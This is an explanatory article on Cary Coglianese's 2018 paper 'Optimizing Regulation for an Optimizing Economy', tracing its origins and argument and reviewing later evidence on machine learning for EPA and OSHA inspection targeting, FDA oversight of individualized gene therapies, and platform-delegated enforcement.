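# Cary Coglianese's "Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy" (2018)

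## Origins of the article, 2014 to 2018

*Optimizing Regulation for an Optimizing Economy* (2018) is a thirteen-page article by the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese that opens volume 4 of the University of Pennsylvania Journal of Law and Public Affairs. Coglianese argues that businesses now use technology to tailor what they sell to each customer, while government still oversees them through rules that treat everyone the same. He concludes that regulators will need staff, computers and data good enough for them to optimize too if they are to keep protecting the public.

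"Optimizing economy" is Coglianese's own name for this kind of business. His examples in the article's abstract are Airbnb, Uber, fintech firms (which deliver financial services through software) and precision medicine, in which doctors choose a treatment to suit a patient's genes. He calls their common feature contextualization, which means fitting a product, price or decision to the circumstances of one person or case.

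Coglianese works on administrative law, the law that governs how government agencies act. He is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he has directed the Penn Program on Regulation, a research center, since 2006. Before that he spent twelve years at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. Much of his research tests whether a way of regulating does what its designers hoped, so he came to machine learning through the study of agencies rather than through computer science.

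### Regulators, market failure and machine learning

A regulator is a government agency that makes and enforces binding rules for private conduct. In *Regulatory policy*, Kenworthy (2025) distinguishes two types of regulation. Economic regulation sets prices, output, service and entry in a particular industry. In the United States, it dates back to the late 1800s. Social regulation, which began growing rapidly in the late 1960s, is meant to serve the interests of consumers and workers.

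After writing a rule, an agency has to find out whether firms obey it. This usually means sending inspectors, and agencies rarely have enough of them. Coglianese reports in *Deploying Machine Learning for a Sustainable Future* (2020) that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect no more than about 10 percent of the facilities that hold a water discharge permit each year. Choosing those facilities well requires predicting which ones are likely to be violating the rules.

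The usual case for having regulators is market failure, in which markets left alone harm the public. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, has published an example in which making a ton of steel costs a mill $50 and causes $10 worth of pollution. The mill pays only the $50 and other people bear the $10, so it makes more steel than it would if it had to pay for both. Economists call the $10 an externality. A $10 tax on each ton would make the mill pay for the damage, or a regulator could limit the mill's emissions. Either way, someone in government has to work out how much damage the pollution does. Hidden product defects are another kind of market failure, because buyers can't avoid a danger that only the seller knows about.

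Machine learning is a family of computer methods that find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. In the 2020 chapter Coglianese explains it by contrast with regression, the standard statistical technique. Suppose an agency wants to predict how many violations each factory will commit next year. In a regression, an analyst picks the variables, say a factory's age, its size and its past violations. The analyst also picks the form of the equation, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum:

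predicted violations = a + (b × age) + (c × size) + (d × past violations)

The computer then finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit the old records. With machine learning, the analyst specifies what the algorithm should predict and supplies the data, and the algorithm selects the variables and the form of the equation. Coglianese describes a program that tries every combination of variables and every form of equation until it finds the one that predicts best. Real algorithms take shortcuts because the combinations quickly become too many to try, but his description is good enough for his purposes.

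*The Usefulness—and Possible Dangers—of Machine Learning* (2017), published in the Penn Program on Regulation's online publication, The Regulatory Review, describes a 2016 talk in which the Penn computer scientist Aaron Roth explained a problem with machine learning. Given enough freedom, a program can always find some complicated rule that fits past data perfectly. But a lender needs to predict whether the next applicant will repay, and a rule that fits every quirk of last year's loans may do that badly. Simple rules tend to work better on new cases, and complex ones need far more data. This is also why analysts test an algorithm on new cases before relying on it.

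These algorithms also predict without explaining causes, as Coglianese points out in a note to the chapter. An agency could learn that a factory is probably breaking the law without learning why. The reason hardly matters when the agency is deciding where to send an inspector, but it matters much more when the agency is writing a rule, because the writer needs to know what the factory should do differently.

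### The Kauffman initiative and the 2016 essay

The article began as a commission about startups. The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, a Kansas City philanthropy that promotes entrepreneurship, had watched the rate of business creation in the United States stay flat or fall for several years. The turnover of businesses and jobs was also declining, even in high technology. In February 2014, at its annual address in Washington, the foundation announced a two-year search for remedies, which it describes in *Stimulating Entrepreneurial Growth*.

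Mandel and Carew's *Innovation in a Rules Bound World* (2015) came out of a Kauffman-funded conference in Washington in March 2015. It describes regulators as identifying an existing market failure and then issuing rules to correct it. This approach works best when markets change slowly and predictably. It is harder to apply to a disruptive product, because regulators have to write the rule while the market is still taking shape.

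The initiative ended with an online collection of essays in eight sections, edited by Dane Stangler. The Kauffman Foundation summarized the collection in its *New Entrepreneurial Growth Agenda*. The essays cover skills, cities, inequality and tax. The foundation's recommendations include a visa for startup founders and a safety net for people who leave a job to try starting a business. On regulation, it recommends clearing away outdated processes and giving regulators "adequate resources to strike a balance between innovation and its effects."

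Coglianese's contribution is close to that last recommendation. In *Optimizing Government for an Optimizing Economy*, Coglianese (2016) told readers who wanted more startups that the government would need better people and better machines to oversee them. This was not an obvious argument to make in a volume where, by the foundation's own summary, regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to new firms was a common theme. But he also warned the government against stifling innovation, as well as against ignoring new risks, according to *Smarter Regulation for the “Optimizing Economy”*, a summary Jessica Bassett wrote for The Regulatory Review soon after the essay came out.

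The essay also circulated as a working paper of Penn's Institute for Law and Economics, dated June 2016 in a Penn Program on Regulation reading list.

### The Optimizing Government Project

Three months later, Coglianese had a research project under way that took its name from the first two words of the essay's title. The Optimizing Government Project brought together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study how governments might use machine learning. Penn's Fels Policy Research Initiative funded it, according to the Penn Program on Regulation's *About Us*. Coglianese started and led the project, and The Regulatory Review's *Optimizing Government* (2017) credits the criminologist Richard Berk as co-founder. The project's main activity was a series of seven workshops, which the Penn Program on Regulation lists from September 22, 2016 to April 11, 2017.

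The first three dealt with fairness. Roth's talk at the opening session described several ways an algorithm can treat people unfairly without anyone intending it. Police data record arrests, not crimes, so a program trained on them also learns whom the police tend to arrest. A lender who wrongly turns away a whole group never sees that its members would have repaid, and so never corrects the mistake. If richer applicants hire SAT tutors and poorer ones don't, the same score means different things in the two groups, and a single rule that treats scores as a sign of creditworthiness shuts out poor applicants who would have repaid.

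According to The Regulatory Review, Berk replied that curing such problems often reduces accuracy, and that before anyone builds the algorithm, a person has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Roth added that judges make similar trade-offs all the time, but that nobody can measure them. The second workshop covered what fair and equal treatment requires, and the third covered how meeting one definition of fairness can mean violating another.

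The December 2016 workshop was about how regulators should respond to robo-advisors, programs that recommend health and retirement plans to consumers. It was the only one of the seven workshops that dealt mainly with overseeing private firms' algorithms, although the 2016 essay starts from that problem. The next two workshops, in February and March 2017, returned to the government's own use of the technology. Both were about whether officials can rely on a "black box", a program whose reasoning nobody can easily follow, and still be open and accountable to the public.

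The last workshop dealt with practice. Its main case, described in The Regulatory Review's *How Machine Learning Can Improve Public Sector Services* (2017), was child protection in Allegheny County, which surrounds Pittsburgh. County staff had long used intake forms to decide which reports of possible danger to investigate. According to Dennis Culhane, a Penn professor of social policy, staff had screened out four out of five of the children who died. In 2016 the county added a model that uses health, justice and employment records to give each report a risk score, though a caseworker still makes the decision. Culhane said early analysis showed far fewer false alarms and better detection of children in real danger. He did not help build the tool, which makes his account more credible, but further research was still under way when he spoke.

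Coglianese spoke on the law at the same session, drawing on *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr 2017), which is about whether agencies may lawfully use such tools. He thought the tools fit "comfortably" within existing doctrine. Courts already leave most discretionary choices, such as which restaurants to inspect, to the agency, and he expected judges to treat an algorithm much as they treat cost-benefit analysis. A tool that only advises a human official would be even easier to defend.

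### From "government" to "regulation"

The journal version followed in 2018, and Coglianese posted it to SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on December 12 of that year. The project's list of publications in the Penn Program on Regulation's *Working Papers* (2022) includes the 2016 essay but not the 2018 article.

The two abstracts are close to identical. Each has seven sentences, and three of the seven match word for word apart from a few commas. The changes that matter are these:

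| 2016 essay | 2018 article |
|---|---|
| "Much entrepreneurial growth" | "Much economic activity" |
| "optimizing government" | "optimizing system of regulatory oversight" |
| "the government workforce" | "the regulatory workforce" |
| "the government will continue to play a crucial role" | "government regulators will continue to play a crucial role" |

Three of these four changes narrow the claim. Besides regulating, governments pay pensions, run child welfare offices and replace street lights. Allegheny County's risk scores were an example of optimizing government, but the 2018 wording excludes them because the county was running its own service, not regulating a business.

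The narrower version of the argument is better. Coglianese argues that general rules fit badly with companies that treat every customer differently. That problem applies to a regulator facing Uber or a maker of gene-specific drugs, but not to a caseworker, who has always decided about one child at a time.

By contrast, the change in the opening words gives the 2018 article a broader scope than the essay, because "economic activity" includes established banks and hospitals as well as startups. The new claim is also safer, since most readers would grant that much economic activity now involves such technology. To show that this technology drives much of the country's entrepreneurial growth, Coglianese would need evidence on where new firms come from, and he was writing for a foundation worried that too few were appearing.

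The keywords changed along with the abstract. Coglianese listed "entrepreneurship", "public employees" and "government staff" for the essay. In 2018, terms such as "regulatory management" and "risk" replaced them. Machine learning stayed on the SSRN list, but a shorter list on Coglianese's author page at the repository Bepress has "data analysis" instead.

The revision did not change the substance of the proposal. The examples are the same, market failure is still the reason for having regulators, and the four recommendations are still better-trained staff, better computers, fuller data and lessons from earlier waves of technology. The article also keeps the essay's broader word, "government", in a couple of places, saying that "government's" computer systems need improving and that "government" must follow the private sector's lead. The word may be left over from the essay, but it is also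 accurate. One of the essay's proposals, in The Regulatory Review's summary, was to combine databases from across the federal government, which no single regulator has the power to do.

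## The argument of the 2018 article

In the abstract of the 2018 article, Coglianese's argument comes down to six steps:

1. Much economic activity in the United States now comes from technologies that optimize through contextualization.
2. Government has traditionally overseen the economy through general rules that aim to treat everyone equally.
3. Business is moving the other way, toward treating each customer individually, and this makes oversight harder.
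4. Markets will still fail in such an economy, so the public will still need regulators.
5. To protect the public, regulators will have to follow the private sector's lead and learn to optimize too.
6. They should therefore start now on four things: a more skilled workforce, better computing, fuller data and lessons from earlier periods of technological change.

Step 5 is the most open to doubt, because someone can agree that oversight has become harder and still question whether regulators should respond by copying the firms they oversee.

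### What makes an economy "optimizing"

According to The Regulatory Review, Coglianese's 2016 essay gave the optimizing economy three features: customization, reliance on machine learning, and better use of distributed resources. Precision medicine is the clearest example of customization. A fintech lender might use machine learning to set a different interest rate for every applicant. Distributed resources, such as spare bedrooms and parked cars, belong to many people and sit idle much of the time. Airbnb finds guests for the bedrooms, and Uber finds passengers for the cars.

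The 2018 abstract mentions customization and the matching of resources to buyers, but machine learning appears only among the keywords, which makes sense because it is a tool that firms use to customize and match. Few of the examples have all three features. Airbnb hosts don't customize the bedroom for each guest, and drug companies don't rent out other people's idle property. The examples all involve contextualization, which tailors and family doctors have always done and which software makes cheap enough to do for millions of customers.

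Coglianese also claimed that these businesses do more than add to the economy, because they optimize "existing resources, goods, and services." This is true of Airbnb, which started with rooms that already existed, but less true of a drug that nobody could make before. A city already has rules for lodging and has to work out how to apply them to a spare bedroom, while a new kind of drug may require new science as well as new rules.

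In an essay on regulating new technology, written about three years after the article, Coglianese lists "optimizing economy" alongside "sharing economy", "platform economy" and several other terms, and tells readers to choose their own label.

### The optimization mismatch

In the 2016 essay, Coglianese calls the gap between steps 2 and 3 the "optimization mismatch". He writes in a separate work, *Moving Toward Personalized Law*, that general rules save officials from deciding every case individually. But because rules are generalizations, they are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive: they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover.

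Suppose a city requires sprinklers in any building that rents out rooms by the night. The rule made sense when nearly all such buildings were hotels. Now it also covers a retired couple who rent out a spare bedroom two weekends a year, and they will probably stop renting rather than pay for sprinklers. So the city exempts anyone who rents out fewer than five rooms at one address. An investor with forty apartments at forty addresses is now exempt too. The city could tolerate such cases when they were rare, but a platform like Airbnb makes them common.

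Uniform products are also easier to check. An inspector who tests one toaster learns something about every toaster of that model. If a lender prices every loan individually, an inspector who looks at one offer learns mostly about one customer.

Still, the mismatch is narrower than Coglianese's wording suggests. A ban on fraud is a very general rule, yet it applies to a million different loan offers. In his later essay on new technology, Coglianese describes two kinds of general rule that cope with variety. Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, so the regulator can state the problem in very general terms and leave the specifics to be defined by the harm that occurs. Management-based regulation gives every firm the same duty to study the risks of its own products and plan how to control them, but lets each firm work out its own measures. He cites a study in which facilities in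 US states with such laws cut their toxic pollution more than facilities elsewhere, at least for the first six years.

Coglianese admits that liability and planning requirements both have limits. Insurance and bankruptcy weaken the fear of liability, and planning can become a paperwork exercise. But the two approaches show that the rules that fit an optimizing economy badly are mainly detailed ones that tell every firm to take the same steps.

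### Unknown risks and finer monitoring

The 2016 essay adds two difficulties, according to The Regulatory Review. Optimizing products are so new that regulators have trouble telling whether they carry risks, and which ones. The more specific a product becomes, the more precisely someone has to monitor it.

Regulators' lack of knowledge about new products should become less of a problem with time. Coglianese points out in the later essay that regulators can confidently demand fire-resistant materials because building codes rest on centuries of accumulated knowledge. Nobody knows that much about a new product, but regulators can learn. The need for precision lasts longer, since a product that differs for every customer today will still do so in thirty years. It is therefore the better reason for permanently changing how agencies work.

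The essay's example is a medicine customized to a patient's genes. Making it takes great precision, which in itself "makes the government's job in overseeing product quality that much harder."

For a standard pill, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually looks for trials showing that the drug works and is safe enough in a large group of patients. After that, it mostly has to check that the factory keeps making the same pill, with the right ingredient at the right dose and no contamination. The FDA can learn a good deal about a whole batch from a few samples.

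The simpler of two ways to match a drug to a patient's genes is to make an ordinary pill and give it only to patients with a certain gene variant. The regulator then has to check the genetic test as well as the pill. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients carry the variant and the test is right 95 percent of the time. It will find 95 of the carriers but wrongly flag 45 of the other 900 patients. If only carriers benefit, about a third of the 140 patients who get the pill are taking it for nothing, even though the factory made every pill perfectly.

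In the harder case the maker designs the medicine itself around the patient's mutation. It might be a gene editor, which finds a particular stretch of DNA and changes it. A regulator would then have several questions that don't come up with a standard pill:

- Does this mutation actually cause this patient's disease?
- Does the therapy act on that cause?
- Does the editor also change DNA in other places? The places at risk depend on the sequence it looks for and on the patient's own genome, so a clean result for one version doesn't settle the matter for the next.
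- Is this particular version potent enough, and is the clinic giving it to the right person?

The FDA has started to deal with such products. In February 2026 it issued draft guidance for therapies with too few patients for a randomized trial, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). Makers must identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and directly target the underlying biology. OTS's *FDAs Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026) explains that the draft refers makers to earlier FDA guidance for safety studies and potency tests. The regulator therefore has more to check and fewer patients to learn from, which is the difficulty Coglianese described.

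Part of the agency's response, though, is to look for what the individual products have in common. A second draft guidance, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (October 2026), covers products with several variants that a maker develops under a single application to test them in people, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on individualized gene editing products*. Its recommendations are non-binding, and the agency took comments on it until November 27. When the FDA presented the February draft, Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of its drug center, said that one trial could cover a collection of diseases because the treatments use similar methods. She also said the agency's standards had not changed, RAPS reported. The FDA needs people who know gene editing very well to review the shared parts of a treatment once, but it could do this without machine learning.

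### The four recommendations

The recommendation about staff has the most detail behind it. According to The Regulatory Review, Coglianese argued in the 2016 essay that agencies must attract and keep employees who understand complex data analysis if they are to monitor private firms' machine learning and respond when it causes trouble. The 2018 article also covers tools that agencies run themselves. In the later essay, Coglianese cites pages 10 and 11 of the 2018 article for the point that agencies need people who can "design and deploy" such tools in their own setting.

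By 2018, Coglianese was writing that regulators' staff would be the most important ingredient in regulating new technology. In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *Regulators Look to New Tools, Tactics to Keep Pace with Innovation*, he said staffing depends partly on pay and partly on attracting talented people who want to serve the public.

In the 2018 abstract, Coglianese calls in general terms for better computing and fuller data. The 2016 essay linked the two in a plan to combine federal databases and apply machine learning to them. Suppose one agency records a chemical plant's spills and another records its injuries. Neither record looks alarming alone, but together they might suggest that the plant is badly run. Combining them requires knowing that both records belong to the same plant, which the agencies may list under different names. This is why Coglianese later asked for common identifiers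 across datasets. He also asked for cybersecurity protections, which a combined database would certainly need because a thief could take everything at once.

The last recommendation is to "draw on policy lessons from other periods of technological innovations." Coglianese doesn't name the periods or the lessons in the abstract. The recommendation is also in slight tension with the rest of his argument, because the more the old lessons apply, the less the optimizing economy needs a new kind of regulator.

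### Two errors to avoid

In his 2016 essay, Coglianese warned against ignoring new risks and against stifling innovation. Neither warning appears explicitly in the 2018 abstract. The closest remark there is that government should "properly balance policy goals".

An agency that guards against one of these errors tends to commit more of the other. Suppose it reviews 100 new products, 10 of them dangerous, and can't tell very well which those are. If it blocks every product that looks doubtful, it might let only 1 dangerous product through but block 40 safe ones. If it is less strict, it might block only 10 safe products but let 6 dangerous ones through. Better information can reduce both kinds of error by helping the agency tell dangerous products from safe ones more reliably. This is a strong reason to spend money on staff and data, but it would be just as strong without the mismatch, for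 example in an economy of steel mills.

Agencies also hear more about the dangerous products they allow than about the safe ones they block. People hurt by a dangerous product complain, but blocking a safe one leaves little evidence, much as the lender in Roth's talk never finds out that the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

### Understanding algorithms and using them

Step 5 conflates the claim that regulators must understand the algorithms private firms use with the claim that regulators must use algorithms themselves. Coglianese commits himself to both in the 2018 abstract, since he wants government to "build up its own capacity for optimization." But the newness and complexity of firms' products mostly support the first claim, and regulators can understand an algorithm without using one.

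An examiner who wants to know whether a lender's algorithm treats some neighborhoods unfairly could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the address and compare the offers. She would have to know that an address can stand in for race and how to design a fair test, but she could do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. An agency can also use algorithms without understanding those of private firms, for example to choose which factories to inspect, when the factories themselves may not use any.

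An optimizing firm makes far too many decisions for people to check each one, but they can check a random sample. If an examiner picks 1,000 of a lender's loan decisions at random and checks them by hand, she can estimate the share of bad ones to within about 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The margin is practically the same whether the lender made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million.

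Random checks tend to miss rare harms. If an algorithm causes serious harm in one decision out of 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of including a case. An examiner would have to check roughly 300,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. Contextualization makes this a concern because a firm that treats every customer differently can treat most of them well and a small group very badly. The practical choice is then software that searches all the decisions for suspicious ones, and machine learning may well be the best kind. So the mismatch gives regulators a reason to use algorithms, but only for harms that are rare or fall on small groups.

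Coglianese gave another reason in the 2016 essay. According to The Regulatory Review, research at his Penn center showed that using machine learning across several datasets can help regulators use their limited resources more efficiently. That may be true, but agencies would be short of inspectors even if the economy were not optimizing.

Coglianese separates the two claims more clearly in the later essay. He writes that regulators must monitor and analyze innovations "no matter what kind of regulatory strategy they adopt", but that they need people to build tools only "if" they decide to rely on them.

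### Leaving enforcement to the platforms

Even where only an algorithm can find the harm, the government does not have to run the algorithm itself. Arun Sundararajan, a business professor at New York University, would leave the work to the companies that already hold the data, an approach he calls "data-driven delegation" in *What Governments Can Learn From Airbnb And the Sharing Economy* (2016).

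Sundararajan starts with hotel tax. A city that wants to tax Airbnb stays could try to register hundreds of thousands of hosts, many of whom rent only occasionally and don't want to sign up. Or it could have Airbnb calculate the tax, collect it and pass it on, as a growing number of cities were trying in 2016. He expects this second approach to bring in more money, and the city never has to see detailed records about individual users. He admits that the task is technologically trivial, but he likes it as a precedent for harder ones.

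Of the harder cases, Coglianese discusses racial discrimination most. He cites research suggesting that Airbnb hosts were less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. One refusal is weak evidence of discrimination, but a platform has data on every request a person accepts or turns down. Uber and Lyft, he argues, could easily flag drivers whose refusals follow a suspicious pattern. Governments could make the platforms responsible for enforcing the law and ask them for audited records of compliance. He prefers this to making platforms hand their raw data to the government, which he thinks would threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets. The platforms also have the talent to analyze the data. Google built a system that predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches, and he doubts that it would have existed if Google had been told to give its search data to the Centers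 for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

This is a serious alternative to step 5, because firms would do the optimizing and the government would read the audits. The best reply is that someone still has to check the platforms. A platform loses little by collecting a tax that guests pay, but reporting discrimination by its own drivers would lose it drivers and invite lawsuits. Sundararajan's flu example also supports his critics. He says that the Google system got worse after a couple of years. The CDC could compare it with its own tracking system, but a regulator that had delegated everything would have had no such system.

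Sundararajan thinks platforms could give regulators audited summaries instead of raw data, as public companies already do with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But accountants have detailed rules for what counts as profit, while there is no agreed measure of fairness in an algorithm, as Coglianese notes in the later essay. A platform could therefore choose a measure that its algorithm would pass. Coglianese also writes there that agencies overseeing how firms manage their own risks need auditors who can tell serious efforts from box-ticking. Even with delegation, then, regulators would still need people who understand algorithms, though they might run far fewer of their own.

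Each platform would also see only its own records. A driver who works for both Uber and Lyft might turn away Black passengers too rarely on either platform for that company to notice, and only someone with both sets of records would see the pattern.

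## Agency uses of machine learning: the proposals and the tests since

Coglianese doesn't name a specific agency use of machine learning in the 2018 abstract, so his most specific early proposal is the plan in the 2016 essay to combine federal databases. Researchers have since tested machine learning mainly on inspections, with good results, though the most impressive figure comes from a simulation. There is little evidence about linking databases across agencies.

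### The Penn study

Coglianese's own evidence came from research at the Penn Program on Regulation. In one sentence of his 2020 chapter, he reports that machine learning "markedly improved the accuracy of inspection targeting" when the researchers could combine a facility's EPA and workplace safety records with public financial data. He gives no figures.

This is probably the project that Adam Finkel, then the program's executive director, described in The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*. Finkel had once directed health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had about 2,000 inspectors for more than 8 million workplaces. When OSHA wasn't answering a complaint or investigating an accident, it chose sites solely by the injury rate each employer had reported for the previous year. Finkel argued that this sent inspectors to many firms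 that were obeying the rules and missed firms that underreported injuries or whose dangerous conditions hadn't hurt anyone yet.

His team started with OSHA's inspections from 2008 and 2009. They added each site's record under the EPA's air, water and hazardous waste programs and under other labor laws, such as those on overtime pay. They were also adding credit scores, debts, sales growth and changes of ownership, because they suspected that firms in financial trouble were more dangerous to work for. As a check, they planned to count how many fatal accidents from 2010 to 2012 happened at sites that OSHA could have inspected earlier but hadn't.

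Finkel reported one early result in which OSHA's penalties indicated conditions more than five times as severe at the EPA's "problem sites" as at sites the EPA had never inspected. This is suggestive, but the EPA has little reason to visit a small warehouse, so some of the gap probably reflects the size and type of business, which OSHA could already see. To show that linking the databases helps, the team would have to compare a model that uses the EPA records with one that doesn't.

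### How inspection targeting works

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 sites, 100 of which are violating the rules, and can make 100 inspections a year. If it picks sites at random, it will find about 10 violators. It could instead use a model to give every site a risk score based on past records, then inspect the 100 sites with the highest scores. If the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violator, is 30 percent at those sites, the agency will find 30 violators with the same staff.

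The model triples the hit rate of random choice, but experienced inspectors don't choose at random. If they would have found 20 violators on their own, the model's 30 is a gain of only 50 percent. Even with the model, inspectors find no violation in 70 inspections and never visit 70 of the violators.

### Water pollution: a simulation

Coglianese's 2020 chapter gives a much larger figure: machine learning could make the EPA's targeting of Clean Water Act inspections as much as 600 percent more efficient. The estimate comes from Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, who published it in 2018 while at Stanford. They trained their models on past inspections, using data such as each facility's location, industry and inspection history. They then scored every facility, including those that had never been inspected (Stanford News, 2018). They calculated that inspectors who went where the scores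 were highest could expect to find over seven times as many violations.

That figure holds only if the government can send its inspectors anywhere. The researchers also tested more realistic plans, in which every facility kept some chance of an inspection and each state stayed within its own inspection budget. These limits reduced the gain to a doubling, which is the more useful estimate because states share the work of enforcing the Act and can't simply lend inspectors to one another.

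Both figures are simulations, because nobody inspected the sites the models picked. This is a problem because past inspections cover sites that someone had a reason to inspect. If inspectors visit small farms only after a neighbor complains, most of those visits will find a violation, and a model trained on those records may rate small farms in general as dangerous. Statisticians call this selection bias, and the surest way to measure its effect is to inspect the sites the models pick.

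### Hazardous waste: a field test

The EPA did this for hazardous waste. It had been working since early 2015 with the University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab, whose director, the economist Michael Greenstone, presented the early results in October 2018. Greenstone explains in *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (2018) that the model draws on 15 years of records, including each site's history under other environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act. It uses decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site has violated the rules in the last five years or whether it shipped more than five tons of waste. The type of algorithm he describes, a random forest, combines the answers of many such trees into one score.

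The researchers trained the model on records from 2000 to 2013 and had it predict violations in 2014. It did about 50 percent better than the EPA's usual choices at finding severe violations. But its data covered only about 2 percent of sites, according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, a summary of the research. EPA officials were not convinced, so the researchers proposed a competition, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab.

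The test covered "large quantity generators", the facilities that produce the most hazardous waste. The EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect over several years, according to the abstract of economist Katherine Meckel's talk *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (2019). In the preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22 percent of the sites the EPA chose and 40 percent of those the model chose.

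The research summary gives the model's advantage as 79 percent in the field, compared with 46 percent in the estimate from past data. The lab's website gives 82 percent, which matches a rise from 22 to 40, so it may be an older figure, but the difference hardly matters. The model did better in the field than in the estimate, which is surprising because selection bias could easily have made it do worse. One likely reason is that a test on old records can only count sites the EPA had already inspected, while in the field the model could also pick sites the EPA had overlooked.

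Greenstone calculated that the EPA would have found 214 more severe violators by using the model in fiscal year 2017, when it made about 1,190 of these inspections. This assumes that 40 percent of the sites picked by the model would be severe violators, however many sites the EPA inspected. More inspections would have included sites with lower scores, so the real number would probably be smaller.

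Still, this is the best evidence for Coglianese's general proposal. The lab says the EPA now uses the model nationwide and has set up a National Targeting Center to offer similar tools to its regional offices and the states.

Even with better targeting, the agency had too few inspectors. In April 2026 the EPA's inspector general reported that inspections of large generators had fallen 20 percent below quota from 2020 to 2024, according to Borst (2026) in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Watchdog*. Borst adds that the EPA and the states had inspected 5,499 of 6,827 sites and found violations at 4,661, or 85 percent of those inspected. A model that predicted only whether a large generator had some violation would therefore be close to useless, because guessing yes every time would usually be right. The Chicago model is useful because it targets severe violations. If inspectors have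 to reach every large generator within five years, a model mostly changes the order of their visits, though it is better to find a severe violation in the first year than in the fifth.

*The Robot Made Me Do It*, a J-PAL project from a 2026 funding round, proposes a randomized trial of a risk-scoring model for Clean Air Act inspections. Some inspectors would get the risk scores earlier than others, and the researchers would survey them on whether the scores changed their beliefs and their choice of sites. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double the detection of violations, but only if inspectors use it.

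### Workplace safety: injuries instead of violations

OSHA inspects workplaces to reduce injuries, and listing violations is only a means to that end. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, measured injuries directly. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a program that each year listed about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and about 7,000 with the next highest. Many local offices couldn't visit every site on their list, so software chose a random group for them to inspect (Johnson et al., appendix). The sites it didn't choose had similarly bad records, so the researchers could attribute later differences in injuries to the inspections.

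On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. The blog post Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the paper's estimate that each inspection was worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times what it cost OSHA. The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved if OSHA had chosen the sites differently:

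| How OSHA chooses sites | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Random picks from the high-injury list (the actual program) | 1.0 |
| Worst injury record over four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction in injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

The last three rows are estimates, since OSHA never used those rules. But they rest on a real experiment, which makes them more reliable than the water pollution figures. They also don't depend on hindsight, because models trained only on the 2001 to 2006 lists did about as well on the lists from 2007 to 2010. The estimates apply only to workplaces that already had high injury rates, and reveal little about the millions OSHA never listed.

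The four-year rule in the second row delivers three-quarters of the possible gain, and anyone with a spreadsheet could apply it, which weakens the case for machine learning. Conversable Economist suggests that the rule works because one terrible year may be bad luck, but four are probably a sign of a real problem. The post concludes that regulators may do better to use machine learning to check their rules, and then adopt a simple rule that they can explain. That seems right for OSHA, although going from 1.9 to 2.2 would still prevent about 16 percent more injuries.

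The bottom two rows cover different questions. Suppose a model predicts 20 injuries next year at a foundry and 10 at a warehouse. The foundry's owner already follows every rule, but the work is dangerous, so an inspection would prevent only 1 injury. The warehouse manager has let conveyor belts run without their guards, and an inspection there would prevent 4. Choosing the site with the most predicted injuries would send the inspector to the foundry, even though inspecting the warehouse would prevent three more injuries.

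Learning where inspections do the most good requires comparing similar sites with and without inspections. The researchers used a causal forest, which groups similar workplaces and estimates the effect of inspection separately for each group. Choosing sites by these estimates worked only slightly better than choosing them by predicted injuries, perhaps because inspections can prevent the most injuries where the most occur. The difference could be bigger when sites are chosen by predicted violations, since some violations are mere paperwork. The Chicago field test counted severe violations and did not measure how much pollution was prevented by finding more of them.

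### Why some inspections should stay random

OSHA's random choice of sites made this research possible. An agency that let a model pick every site couldn't repeat it and would stop learning about the sites the model doesn't pick. The problem is worst when people hide what they do. England's Environment Agency, which plans to use AI against illegal waste dumping, estimated in a 2025 survey that only 27 percent of waste crimes were reported to it, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). A model trained on reported crimes partly predicts where people are likely to report them.

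Deterrence is another reason. A manager who works out that her factory has a low risk score can stop worrying about inspectors, and the score may then become inaccurate.

An agency can inspect some sites at random and still find most of the violators it would find by using the model alone. In the invented example, if the agency used the model to choose 80 sites and chose the other 20 at random, it would find about 24 violators in the first group and about 2 in the second, or 26 instead of 30. That is a reasonable loss, because the random inspections would let the agency check whether the model still works.

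### Chemicals and emissions

In the 2020 chapter, Coglianese discusses uses of machine learning well beyond inspections. He cites the 2018 article there for the general point that agencies can overcome the obstacles to using algorithms, so the specific uses that follow belong to his later work. One of them, predicting which coastal areas will flood, would mostly help cities decide where to build levees, but the others would change how agencies regulate.

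The EPA has to work out which of tens of thousands of chemicals might cause cancer, and it can't run animal tests on all of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* explains that machine learning can predict a chemical's toxicity from data on chemicals with related structures. The EPA can then spend its laboratory budget on the chemicals that seem most likely to be toxic. Coglianese cites an estimate that this kind of screening could save close to $1 million for each toxic chemical it identifies.

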